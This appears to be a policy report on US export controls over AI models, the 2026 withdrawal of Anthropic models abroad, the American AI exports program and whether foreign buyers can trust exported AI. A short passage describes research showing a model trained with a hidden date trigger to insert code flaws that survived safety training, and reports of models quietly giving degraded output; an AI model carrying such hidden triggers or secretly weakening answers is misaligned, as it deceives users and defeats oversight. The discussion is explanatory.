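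The military does need models it can rely on, but that need does not justify much of what the government did to Anthropic's other customers. To ensure a model keeps running, the Pentagon can keep a copy on its own classified machines, forbid remote changes by contract and have a second supplier ready. It can also test for unwanted refusals, the problem that worried the appeals court, before relying on the model. The Pentagon can take these measures without the power to switch off a model for other customers, such as a bank in Brazil, though it might well have to bargain hard with the developer.

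### The American SI Exports Program

The main federal programme for spreading American AI abroad began on 23 July 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14320. The Commerce Department has since renamed it the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Companies form consortia that offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. American officials then promote the approved packages abroad as a list of options.

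Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) reports that an American company must lead each consortium in the program, no Chinese company may join, and the package must exclude Chinese technology from all its key layers. The department presumes that the hardware is American enough if at least 51% of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States, a threshold that may be difficult to meet for a package built around chips from Taiwan. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* adds that applicants had to name a target market and the foreign competition there. They had a stronger case if American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology.

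The department was supposed to ask for proposals for the programme by October 2025 but did not open applications until April 2026. They closed on 30 June, the same day Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications. On 16 November the department named the first 33 consortia, according to the Chinese technology news site ITHome. From 30 November, companies could also apply to form an "on-demand" consortium for a single deal. Such a consortium needs to supply only the layers the buyer wants.

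The Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* lists three benefits for members: help from American officials in winning contracts, priority processing of export licences and priority access to federal financing. Faster licensing may be the most valuable, given the reported backlogs and staff departures at the department. The financing is modest by the industry's standards. The Institute for Progress's *America's AI Exports Program* estimates that the two likely lenders have about $305 billion to commit over six years. That is roughly $51 billion a year, or 8% of the $650 billion that the largest American cloud companies were expected to invest in AI in 2026. The same money also has to pay for unrelated projects in energy, transport and mining.

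Because the programme has so little money, the government's choice of which deals to support matters a great deal. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration must use the programme as economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would make anyway. If an American cloud company already plans to build a data centre in Germany, for example, putting the project on an official list adds nothing to American influence. The Institute for Progress (IFP) similarly advises the government to concentrate on contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia instead of the European Union or the Gulf. The two sources are not independent, since Winter-Levy also worked on the IFP report, according to his IFP author page.

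The number of consortia is therefore a poor measure of whether the programme works. IFP suggests measuring how soon the data centres start operating, how fully customers use them and whether they renew their contracts. It warns about projects announced before there is enough demand, citing a large data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled. The first consortia had existed for less than three weeks by early December, so there are no such results yet.

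American officials want the programme to get countries to commit to a full American stack before China has one to sell, but IFP notes that many buyers may find a long-term commitment coercive and prefer to keep their options open. Companies still have a commercial reason to offer the full stack, because a customer can switch hosted models fairly easily but would need years to replace the data centre, the model and the applications together.

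The State Department runs a related effort called Pax Silica, a set of economic security agreements with partner countries. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* pairs it with the exports programme. According to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026), the State Department proposed in August 2026 to spend up to $50 million on a system for certifying the origin of chips, critical minerals and other AI goods so that partner countries can ship them faster. The pilot is with Panama's ports and customs authorities. Reliable records of origin could also help detect smuggling, so the project might serve denial as well as diffusion, though on a very small scale.

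### One department, two policies

The Commerce Department promotes AI exports through its International Trade Administration and restricts them through the Bureau of Industry and Security. On 16 November it named the 33 consortia and announced the new rule on overseas data centres. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and Indonesia, two of the markets IFP wanted the programme to put first. This made the consortium members' priority in licensing more valuable, because more of their likely sales now needed a licence.

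These two policies are more compatible than they first appear, because the United States can sell the use of its chips while keeping control of them. The chip rule exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, so an American cloud company can still equip a data centre in São Paulo. IFP had recommended selling cloud services rather than chips to countries that are not close allies, partly because an American operator can check who its customers are and cut off any that misuse the chips. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), by scholars at Fudan University, had already described American policy in March as a dual track of tighter chip reviews and packaged exports.

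The June order doesn't fit this approach, because it withdrew the hosted services that the department was about to promote. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, told Axios that the strategy behind the exports programme was evidently "no longer relevant" to decision-makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). A White House spokesman said that the administration was balancing innovation with national security. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who works on AI, thought the order might be a one-off, but said companies would need contingency plans in case a layer of their package became unavailable.

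Events so far fit Hoefer's reading better. The department has not publicly imposed another such order, and it later named the consortia. The 78 applications show that American companies still wanted the programme's benefits, but applying costs little compared with building a data centre, and the number of applications does not show what foreign buyers thought.

Anthropic's case shows how confusing it can be when the government both promotes and restricts an AI company. In November the administration was preparing to name Anthropic a "national champion" alongside OpenAI, Nvidia and others, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Hindustan Times. The Pentagon still classed the company as a supply-chain risk. An American trade official could soon recommend Claude to a foreign ministry while another part of the government refused to use it.

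On 20 November, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Data centres are part of the first layer of every export package. If officials enforced his remark literally, American companies could still serve foreign customers from the United States, but they could not offer the local data centres that IFP recommends for governments worried about sovereignty.

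### The Shenzhen meeting

The United States and China have also begun to discuss the risks they share. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice before their next meeting on how to test advanced models prior to release.

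Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions and that AI should not take such actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump separately announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details.

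There is little evidence of a firm military agreement. VOA did not find one in any written statement from the talks. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, without mentioning weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. It also notes that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands. If Bessent's account is accurate, the new understanding is considerably broader than the 2024 one. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

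None of this settled the argument over denial. Bessent said the understanding would not affect the competition, and he called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks. But the planned exchange on testing could eventually affect how long Chinese models lag behind American ones. An American control loses most of its value once a Chinese developer publishes a model with the same ability. If Beijing came to see such releases as a danger to itself, it could hold them back through its proposed licences for publishing large models. That would give Washington more time than any order to an American company could. No agreement to hold back releases was announced in Shenzhen.

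The two governments still openly disagreed about chips. Two days before the leaders met, China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the November rule. Trump told Fox News that week that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

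## Does government control give foreign buyers reason to distrust exported AI?

A Brazilian bank that builds on a foreign model has to trust that the service will keep running, that nobody can read the bank's requests without its consent, and that the model has not been shaped to suit a foreign government. The bank would notice a cut-off within minutes, but it might never learn that someone was reading its requests.

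### Will the service continue?

The worry about American hosted models comes from the Commerce Department's power to impose a licence requirement by letter. The department used that power in June 2026, and two Anthropic models went offline. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers who reached the models through large cloud platforms lost them at the same moment as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on the developer. They add that businesses with the models built into their work had to stop mid-task. A supplier can repair an ordinary fault, but Anthropic could not lawfully restore the service to foreigners without a licence.

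A foreign bank can't tell from any published rule whether it would qualify for early access to the next leading model. Under the June executive order, the government and developers choose "trusted partners" who get a new model early. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long the partners' head start can last, so a model could in theory stay restricted to them indefinitely. November's leading models did go on general sale, however.

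A hosted Chinese model appears safer under Beijing's draft export controls, which would not require a licence for use through an app or an API. But Chinese officials often act through private instructions, as they did over Nvidia's chips, and a foreign customer might learn of such an instruction only when the service stopped. If the bank downloads a Chinese model instead, the remaining risk is that Beijing will withhold later versions. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that Beijing could do so if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

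### Who can read the data?

The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies control, even when it is stored in another country. If an American company runs a data centre in São Paulo, the authorities can therefore still demand a bank's requests to a model hosted there. Since 2008, foreign-intelligence law has also let American agencies require communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. That power could plausibly extend to companies that run hosted models.

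China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is vaguer and broader, obliging organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work and keep it secret. American providers can contest a demand before an independent judge, and some have, but Chinese companies have no comparable protection. In early 2025 DeepSeek told users of its own service, in its privacy policy, that it stored their data in China.

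The bank would probably not find out in either case, because such demands usually come with secrecy orders. Encryption protects a request on its way to the data centre, but in an ordinary service the provider's machines then process it as readable text. Providers also monitor that text to catch misuse, as Anthropic did in 2025, and a government could order a company to use the same access for other purposes. Neither government is publicly known to have collected foreign customers' requests in bulk, but American agencies' use of SWIFT data after 2001 is a reason to take the possibility seriously.

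For privacy, who operates a model matters more than who made it. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) notes that anyone can run an open model privately on local machines. A bank can even disconnect those machines from the internet, which is a far better check than reading a supplier's privacy policy. Some American companies accept this distinction. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 letter from the Little Tech Association, written for 179 founders and member companies, that accepted stricter security rules for models operated from an adversary's territory but generally not for published weights hosted domestically.

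### Has a government shaped what the model does?

China openly regulates what public chatbots say, and a buyer can detect the crudest effects by asking about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. Subtler effects are harder to find. In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of ordinary tests, but in 27% when the request said the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not claim that this was deliberate. It may be a side effect of training the model to avoid political subjects, but the buyer would get the same flawed code whether or not anyone intended it.

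The United States has no equivalent content law, so it has influenced models by pressuring developers. The stricter filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the June order applied worldwide, so foreign customers also got more refusals. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, writes that the prompt behind the dispute amounted to asking the model to fix some code. In Rostoum's view, the government was asking Anthropic to weaken a skill that defenders use every day. The officials were trying to prevent attacks, and nothing suggests that they wanted foreigners to get worse answers. Still, the government had changed how a commercial product behaved in other countries without consulting anyone there.

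A provider could give a customer weaker answers without saying so, which is harder to detect than a refusal. The Stimson Center recounts that when Fable 5 first went on sale, it passed risky requests to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic told users about the switch unless it suspected distillation. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible in those cases too on 11 June. No government had asked for the silent switching, but the episode shows how easily a provider could do the same to selected customers.

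Owning the weights helps less with this problem than with privacy. The bank can test and retrain its copy, which won't change unless the bank changes it. But researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that they could train a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger could run thousands of tests and find nothing. The experiment shows that such a trigger is possible in American models as much as in Chinese ones, but it isn't evidence that any commercial model contains one.

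### An argument any buyer can borrow

The US government has given this worry credibility. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic because of the company's influence over Claude. Its opinion describes how Anthropic trains the model on a written constitution, with principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

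A Brazilian defence ministry could make nearly the same argument. It is in a worse position than the Pentagon because it has less bargaining power over Anthropic and because the company is subject to the powers of a foreign government. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but ruled against the company anyway. A Brazilian official could likewise accept that Washington means well and still see a risk.

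The ruling doesn't prove that American models are unsafe to buy, since the court mostly considered whether the Secretary of War's fears were reasonable. The government had also dropped its claim of secret access to delivered models. That should reassure a foreign ministry that wants to run a copy on its own classified machines, but it is less reassuring for the bank, which uses a model running on another organization's machines.

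### Why a promise is not enough

An American promise never to cut off allies' access to AI would be believable only if breaking it would harm the United States more than keeping it, or if Washington had given up the means to break it. Washington might make such a promise to France sincerely, but two years later officials might believe that a new model could help someone attack American banks. Keeping the promise would then look dangerous, and breaking it would take only a letter. French officials can foresee this, so they give the promise less weight from the start, even if they think well of the people making it. They also know that the next administration may not feel bound by it.

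Economists call this a commitment problem. It is hard to solve here because the power to cut off customers is useful against adversaries, and a state that gave up that power over its friends would have to reliably tell friends from adversaries. That would be difficult with hosted models, since in June Anthropic could not quickly separate even American users from foreign ones.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the problem is worse for AI than for earlier state-run systems, because private companies own the models and owe legal duties to their shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government. A foreign buyer therefore needs promises from both the company and its government, since the company cannot keep its promise once the law forbids it. Foreign sales give buyers some protection, because American developers have a growing income to lose and can be expected to lobby against another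 cut-off, although those sales did not prevent the first one.

A state can also use foreign buyers' dependence as a bargaining tool without cutting off their access. If it can choose which customers regain access first, it can attach conditions. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the United Arab Emirates, which accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. A buyer might find the first set of conditions reasonable and still worry about a second set, which would arrive after it had rebuilt its systems around the American product and switching had become expensive.

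China has the same problem with its hosted models and with models it has not yet released. The commerce ministry says it will approve open releases almost at once, but that policy could change. Beijing cannot take back a model that has already been published, so Chinese developers' open releases give foreign buyers a stronger guarantee of access than any treaty could, though only for the version they have already downloaded.

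### Encryption in the 1990s

Foreign customers have faced American controls on software before. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. For much of the decade, companies could generally export mass-market products only with 40-bit keys, while Americans could use 128-bit keys. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker had 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as many keys to try against the American version. In 1995 a French student used idle computers to break a 40-bit key from Netscape's browser in about eight days.

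Foreign users responded to US export controls by downloading strong encryption that others had put online, and foreign programmers wrote their own. Two Australians produced a free library whose successor, OpenSSL, still protects much of the web. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government lifted most of the controls in 2000, about a decade after the dispute began.

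Foreign distrust was only part of the reason the United States relaxed its export controls on encryption. Academics had published the mathematics, American companies lobbied hard for relief, and online shopping needed security that worked across borders. American browsers dominated the market while the controls were in force, even though foreigners got weaker versions. The controls created foreign competitors in encryption but did not drive customers away from American software in general.

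Open-weight models resemble encryption software because anyone can copy them for almost nothing. Hosted frontier models are different because two capable programmers could replace an encryption program in their spare time, but not a hosted frontier model.

### GPS and Galileo

Satellite navigation is a better comparison for a hosted model, because the user depends on a service that another state runs. The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. According to *GPS SA Event QAs*, a set of official answers about the policy, this began in March 1990 and caused errors of around 100 metres. In *Inside Galileo*, Hein repeats a common account that Washington degraded the signal during the 1991 Gulf War. But according to the official answers, the government stopped degrading it in September 1990 to support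 the campaign and resumed in July 1991.

The European Commission's *Galileo* (February 1999) proposed a European satellite navigation system. Its reasons were that Europe did not control navigation that lives would depend on, that a near-monopoly might later raise charges or change the service, and that European companies could miss a market the Commission expected to reach €40 billion by 2005. The Commission thought a joint system would probably be cheaper, but it wanted firm guarantees against disruption and a full share in control. Washington offered technical cooperation but refused to share control, mainly for military reasons.

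On 1 May 2000, President Clinton announced that the United States would stop blurring civilian GPS signals (*Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, 2000), and the government said it had no intent ever to do so again. Civilian accuracy improved to within about 20 metres. This removed the immediate grievance, but Europe continued with Galileo, its own satellite navigation system. In March 2002 the European Commission was still warning against dependence on the GPS monopoly, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure* (2002).

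American pressure did not stop Galileo either. Space Daily's *US Warns EU Above Galileos Possible Military Conflicts* describes a letter in which Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, asked European defence ministers to pass on his security concerns before a meeting of transport ministers in December 2001. Loyola de Palacio, the European transport commissioner, complained publicly about the pressure. On 26 March 2002 the transport ministers agreed to pay for Galileo, which they expected to surpass GPS by 2008 (RFE/RL, 2002). It began operating in 2016, seventeen years after the Commission proposed it.

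Washington eventually made its promise harder to break. In September 2007 it decided to buy its next generation of satellites without *Selective Availability*, the official name for the blurring feature, according to the US government's page on the subject. A later president therefore could not simply turn the blurring back on in those satellites. Of all these cases, this comes closest to a real commitment, but it came five years after Europe had chosen to build its own system. The United States also kept the ability to deny GPS within a particular region.

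Europe had other motives for building Galileo besides the fear of being cut off from GPS. Hein, who represented Germany in several of the project's study groups, thought many of the official justifications were exaggerated but found two of them sound: ending the GPS monopoly and making Europe a provider of advanced infrastructure. Airbus, Thales and other companies backed the project and predicted it would create more than 100,000 jobs. Europe's armed forces, which had closer ties to Washington and trusted it more than civilian officials did, were less interested. Hein recalls that many of them saw Galileo's encrypted government service as an expensive duplicate because they already had agreements to use GPS.

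Although the United States lost its monopoly, European users never gave up GPS, and most modern phones use both systems. An American colleague told Hein that the competition was the best investment anyone had made in GPS.

Foreign buyers who want to build their own AI, as Europe built the Galileo satellite navigation system, would get less for their money. The European Commission estimated in 1999 that Galileo would cost €2.2 billion to €2.9 billion, and navigation satellites work for a decade or more. A frontier model can cost a comparable amount within a few years and fall behind in months, so the builder would have to keep paying for new models at rising prices. However, buyers can download some AI models for free, an option Europe did not have for satellite navigation in 1999.

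### Satellites sold as free of American controls

Some buyers of commercial satellites tried to avoid American components. In 1999, after allegations that American satellite makers had helped China improve its rockets, the United States moved commercial communications satellites and their parts onto its munitions list. One American part could make a whole European satellite subject to American permission. Alcatel Space, a French manufacturer that later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded with satellites it advertised as "ITAR-free", after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Chinese rockets launched several of them from 2005 onward.

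The label proved unreliable. In 2013 Aeroflex, an American component maker, settled with the State Department for $8 million over unlicensed exports that included electronics used in satellites for China. Thales Alenia blamed its American suppliers for misclassifying the parts and dropped the product line. In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the less strict Commerce Department list but still barred their export to China.

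American manufacturers blamed the controls for their loss of market share in those fifteen years. The controls probably contributed, but the telecommunications crash after 2000 also reduced orders, and European manufacturers had support from their governments. Customers who wanted a cheap Chinese launch had the strongest reason to choose an ITAR-free satellite, because American rules made such a launch almost impossible for anything with American parts. Most operators had no such reason and continued to buy on price and quality.

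Buyers of "sovereign" AI could make Thales Alenia's mistake. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Center for a New American Security's index of national AI projects, in which about 70% of the projects involved a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners were American. A national data centre full of Nvidia chips protects its owner from an American cloud company's decisions, but the owner is still exposed to new American rules on chips.

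### Was June 2026 aimed at allies?

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thinks many Europeans were wrong to conclude that the June order singled out Europe. French politicians called it a "kill switch" against Europe. In *The Anthropic episode*, he replies that officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from all users, including Americans, and seem to have been content with that result.

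On this account, the order targeted foreigners because it relied on export controls, which can restrict what foreigners receive but give no obvious power over an American using an American model at home. Encryption controls in the 1990s also left domestic use alone. Christakis finds that no alternative offered a quick way to withdraw the models from everyone. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, the Defense Production Act is designed to make companies supply things, and no agency can recall an AI model as it could a dangerous drug.

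Christakis also warns that Europe would weaken its own defenders by renouncing the best tools for finding software flaws, and notes that European authorities would have faced pressure to act after a similar warning. But he criticises the procedure for its secrecy, the reported 90-minute ultimatum and the failure to notify allies. He also considers nationality a poor test of danger, since it stopped a French defender of a power grid but not an American criminal.

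His argument about the original order is persuasive, but it fits the events of 26 June less well. That day, Lutnick restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions while allied users had to wait. The decision favored Americans over allies, although the wait lasted only four days and may have reflected how quickly officials could vet each group.

The absence of hostile intent only partly reassures a buyer. It makes a deliberate attempt to coerce Europe less likely than the angriest reactions implied. But although a country can hope to avoid punishment by staying on good terms with Washington, doing so offered no protection from an order issued for other reasons. Christakis himself concludes that the dependence is real and that one government's decision was enough to withdraw a model worldwide.

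### Could government vetting increase trust?

Government control might also make a model more attractive. Airlines around the world buy aircraft that American regulators have certified, and see the certification as a benefit. A bank might similarly prefer a model that experts with access to secret intelligence have tried to break. The American and British governments both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. The British review is particularly useful to other countries because Britain has less reason than the United States to overlook a flaw that serves American interests.

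The comparison with aircraft depends on published standards, which the American framework for frontier models lacks. Its classified test measures how well a model can attack computer networks. A good result might mean that criminals will find the model less useful, but it would not show a foreign bank whether the service will continue or who can read its data. The NSA, which decides which models the framework covers, also collects foreign intelligence, so its involvement may not reassure a foreign ministry. Review also did not protect Fable 5's customers, who lost the model three days after it went on sale.

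Vetting could still help if foreign buyers could see more of it. A report from several governments on whether a model contains hidden behaviour would address a real worry, though current tests cannot rule such behaviour out. For now, vetting is better evidence that a model is safe to release than that foreign buyers can safely depend on it.

### When buyers stay anyway

Foreign buyers who distrust exported AI may still keep using it. Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that foreigners must choose between models they could lose at any time and domestic or open models that are somewhat less advanced and carry their own risks. The open models are largely Chinese. He thinks some countries may accept the weaker option for the sake of independence. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows when that would make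 sense.

Suppose the American model is worth 10 units a year more to the Brazilian bank than the best substitute, and a sudden cut-off would cost the bank 80 units in halted work and hurried repairs. The bank does better by staying as long as the yearly chance of a cut-off is below:

10 ÷ 80 = 12.5%

Now suppose the bank could spend 2 units a year on keeping a substitute ready, which would reduce the damage from 80 units to 20. Because this saves 60 units in a cut-off, it is worthwhile if the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds 2 ÷ 60, or about 3.3%. With the substitute in place, the bank should leave only if that chance exceeds (10 − 2) ÷ 20, or 40%.

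A bank that thinks the risk is 5% a year should therefore keep the American model and pay for a backup. In June, Brian Hengesbaugh of the law firm Baker McKenzie gave companies similar advice, telling them to include the loss of AI models in their continuity plans (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). The approach also resembles what Europe did with GPS.

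The answer depends on the buyer and on the competing models. A defence ministry that would lose 800 units in a cut-off and has no workable backup should stop using the American model if the risk of a cut-off exceeds 1.25% a year. If open-weight models improve until the American model is worth only 4 units more to the bank, the highest annual risk the bank should accept without a backup falls from 12.5% to 5%, even if Washington does nothing new.

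## Did foreign buyers turn away from American AI after June 2026?

Foreign politicians reacted angrily to the June order, but there is little evidence that foreign customers left American providers because of it. Chinese models were gaining users well before June, and Anthropic's revenue kept rising afterwards. Neither fact shows whether foreign customers left, because many users of Chinese models are American and the revenue totals combine foreign and American customers.

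### What politicians and commentators said

Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister and candidate for president in 2027, called the order a wake-up call and said a country that depends on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight", as Bracy reports. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model and no longer could. Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days, so any hospital trial had barely begun.

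In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried reports that the French government's advisory council on AI called the suspension "the materialization of the kill switch". The council added that people had repeatedly pointed out this risk in recent months.

Commentary from India was calmer. Reddy wrote in a policy newsletter article, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, that American oversight had created uncertainty about who would get frontier models and had given countries another reason to discuss AI sovereignty. The article covered the whole American framework, including OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, and did not report any Indian buyer changing supplier.

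James Lewis of CEPA wrote that European and Asian customers were now looking to "less erratic" suppliers, but he named no customers and gave no figures. He also wrote that China already has the larger share of the global AI market. That may be true by some measures of use, but OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more revenue than China's leading AI companies.

Some American companies also encouraged buyers to hedge. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention a post by Palantir advising customers worldwide to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate". Palantir sells software that works with models from many developers, so it gains if customers treat those models as interchangeable.

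### Decisions that were already under way

Most of the decisions that people cite as responses to the order began before it. In early June, the European Commission proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package, a set of measures on chips, AI, cloud computing and open-source software. Canada published a national AI strategy in the week of the order, promising Canadians more choice of AI tools. Bracy also cites a Wired article about dozens of European governments, companies and other organisations that were leaving large American technology firms, or planning to, because they feared a "kill switch". Moving an organisation's computer systems takes months of planning, so most of those projects must have started before 12 June.

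Graylin and Rosenwasser present three new models as responses to the order. One is Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which the company advertised as offering access without borders but had trained before the order. Another is a model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published on 14 June, two days after the order. The city built it on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, and its developers could not have chosen Qwen, retrained it and tested the result in that time.

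The third model, Fugu Ultra, came from the Japanese laboratory Sakana, which was clearly using buyers' fear of export controls to sell it when it promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". But the model was out by 1 July, less than three weeks after the order, so Sakana had almost certainly begun developing it before June.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates that build on Qwen. Both governments' researchers chose Qwen in 2025, before the order existed, so the order cannot have been a reason. Their reasons probably included Qwen's quality, price and handling of Asian languages.

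| Decision | When it became public | What the June order could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| The UAE's K2-Think, built on Qwen | September 2025 | Nothing |
| Singapore's national model moves to Qwen | November 2025 | Nothing |
| Europe's Technological Sovereignty Package | Early June 2026 | Political support for it |
| Canada's national AI strategy | The week of the order | How people received it |
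| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026 | Release date and marketing |
| Rio de Janeiro's model | 14 June 2026 | Release date and marketing |
| Sakana's Fugu Ultra | By 1 July 2026 | Marketing, and perhaps the release date |

The three new models show that their suppliers, Z.ai, Rio and Sakana, expected some demand for AI outside American control, but not how many customers adopted them. Better evidence would be a buyer moving a contract or a government rewriting a procurement rule, in either case citing the June order as the reason. Neither CEPA nor Graylin and Rosenwasser give an example of either. It may be too early to find many, because a ministry can take a year or more to replace a supplier.

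### The OpenRouter figures

Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter lets software developers reach models from many companies through one account. A commonly quoted share for late 2025 is about 15%. Together, the 15% and 61% figures seem to show an abrupt move to Chinese models in 2026.

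The two figures aren't directly comparable because the 61% covers only the most popular models, while the lower shares generally cover all traffic. Shares also depend on the period measured. A study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open models averaged about 13% of weekly traffic over the year to late 2025, but came close to 30% in some weeks. Comparing the yearly average with one of those weeks could wrongly suggest that their share had doubled.

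OpenRouter's shares also count tokens, not money or customers, and this favours cheap models. Suppose American models cost ten times as much per token as Chinese ones. If Chinese models process 61 of every 100 tokens, their share of spending is:

(61 × 1) ÷ (61 × 1 + 39 × 10) ≈ 14%

The tenfold price difference is an assumption, but the 61% would be a much smaller share of the money under any large price gap. A single developer who runs a cheap model all night on a long coding task can also count for more than an office full of people asking an American model short questions.

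OpenRouter's users are not typical buyers either. The service appeals to independent developers and small companies that like to compare models and switch often. A large bank is more likely to buy directly from a developer or through its existing cloud company. OpenRouter's data exclude that use, as well as the use of models that people download and run privately, so they leave out large parts of both the American and the Chinese business. North American accounts produced a little under half of the activity in the 2025 study, so many of the people choosing Chinese models on OpenRouter were not foreign buyers.

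Timing is an even bigger problem with attributing the 61% to the June order. Graylin and Rosenwasser published the figure on 1 July, so the order can explain at most the last 19 days of a rise that had lasted about a year and a half.

### Downloads and surveys

Downloads give a broader view of open-weight models, and they also show a trend that began before June. A study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found in November 2025 that Chinese developers' new models had received about 17% of downloads over the previous year, just ahead of American developers' 15.8%. Downloads are a weak sign of use, though, because a company may download a model once and serve a million people with it, or download the same file every night for automated tests. The count also includes students and researchers who would never have bought an American subscription.

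Surveys can reach the large companies that OpenRouter misses. In November 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 people who make AI decisions at American companies. It estimated that Chinese open-source models had about 1% of companies' paid API use. This suggests that OpenRouter's data may not represent the whole market, but the survey covered only American buyers, and Menlo has a stake in the result because it invests in Anthropic.

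In a 2025 Gartner survey of 241 technology leaders in Western Europe, 61% said that geopolitical factors would make their organisations rely more on local or regional cloud providers. (This figure is unrelated to OpenRouter's 61%.) The question was about cloud computing in general, not AI models, and about what respondents expected to do. They could use more local suppliers and still renew all their American contracts.

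All three studies predate the order, so they are only baselines. Asking the same European executives the same question again, and what they had bought since, would reveal more than a new survey of different people.

### What Anthropic's revenue shows

Any loss of foreign customers should be easiest to see at Anthropic, because the order applied to its products. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator in late October 2026, before a planned stock market listing. Journalists had already seen a confidential draft.

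Anthropic depends on foreign customers much more for usage than for revenue. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of the company's 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion came from the United States, which leaves about $1.6 billion from abroad. In September 2025, however, nearly 80% of consumer use came from outside the United States, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). Anthropic could therefore lose many foreign consumers without losing much revenue, while losing a few foreign banks could reduce it substantially.

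India is a good example of how little an outsider can learn about foreign demand for American AI. Storyboard18's *Anthropic plans to hire in India as Claude AI demand surges* (2025) put India's share of Claude use at 7.2% in September 2025, making it the second-largest market. But IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses nothing specific about Indian customers.

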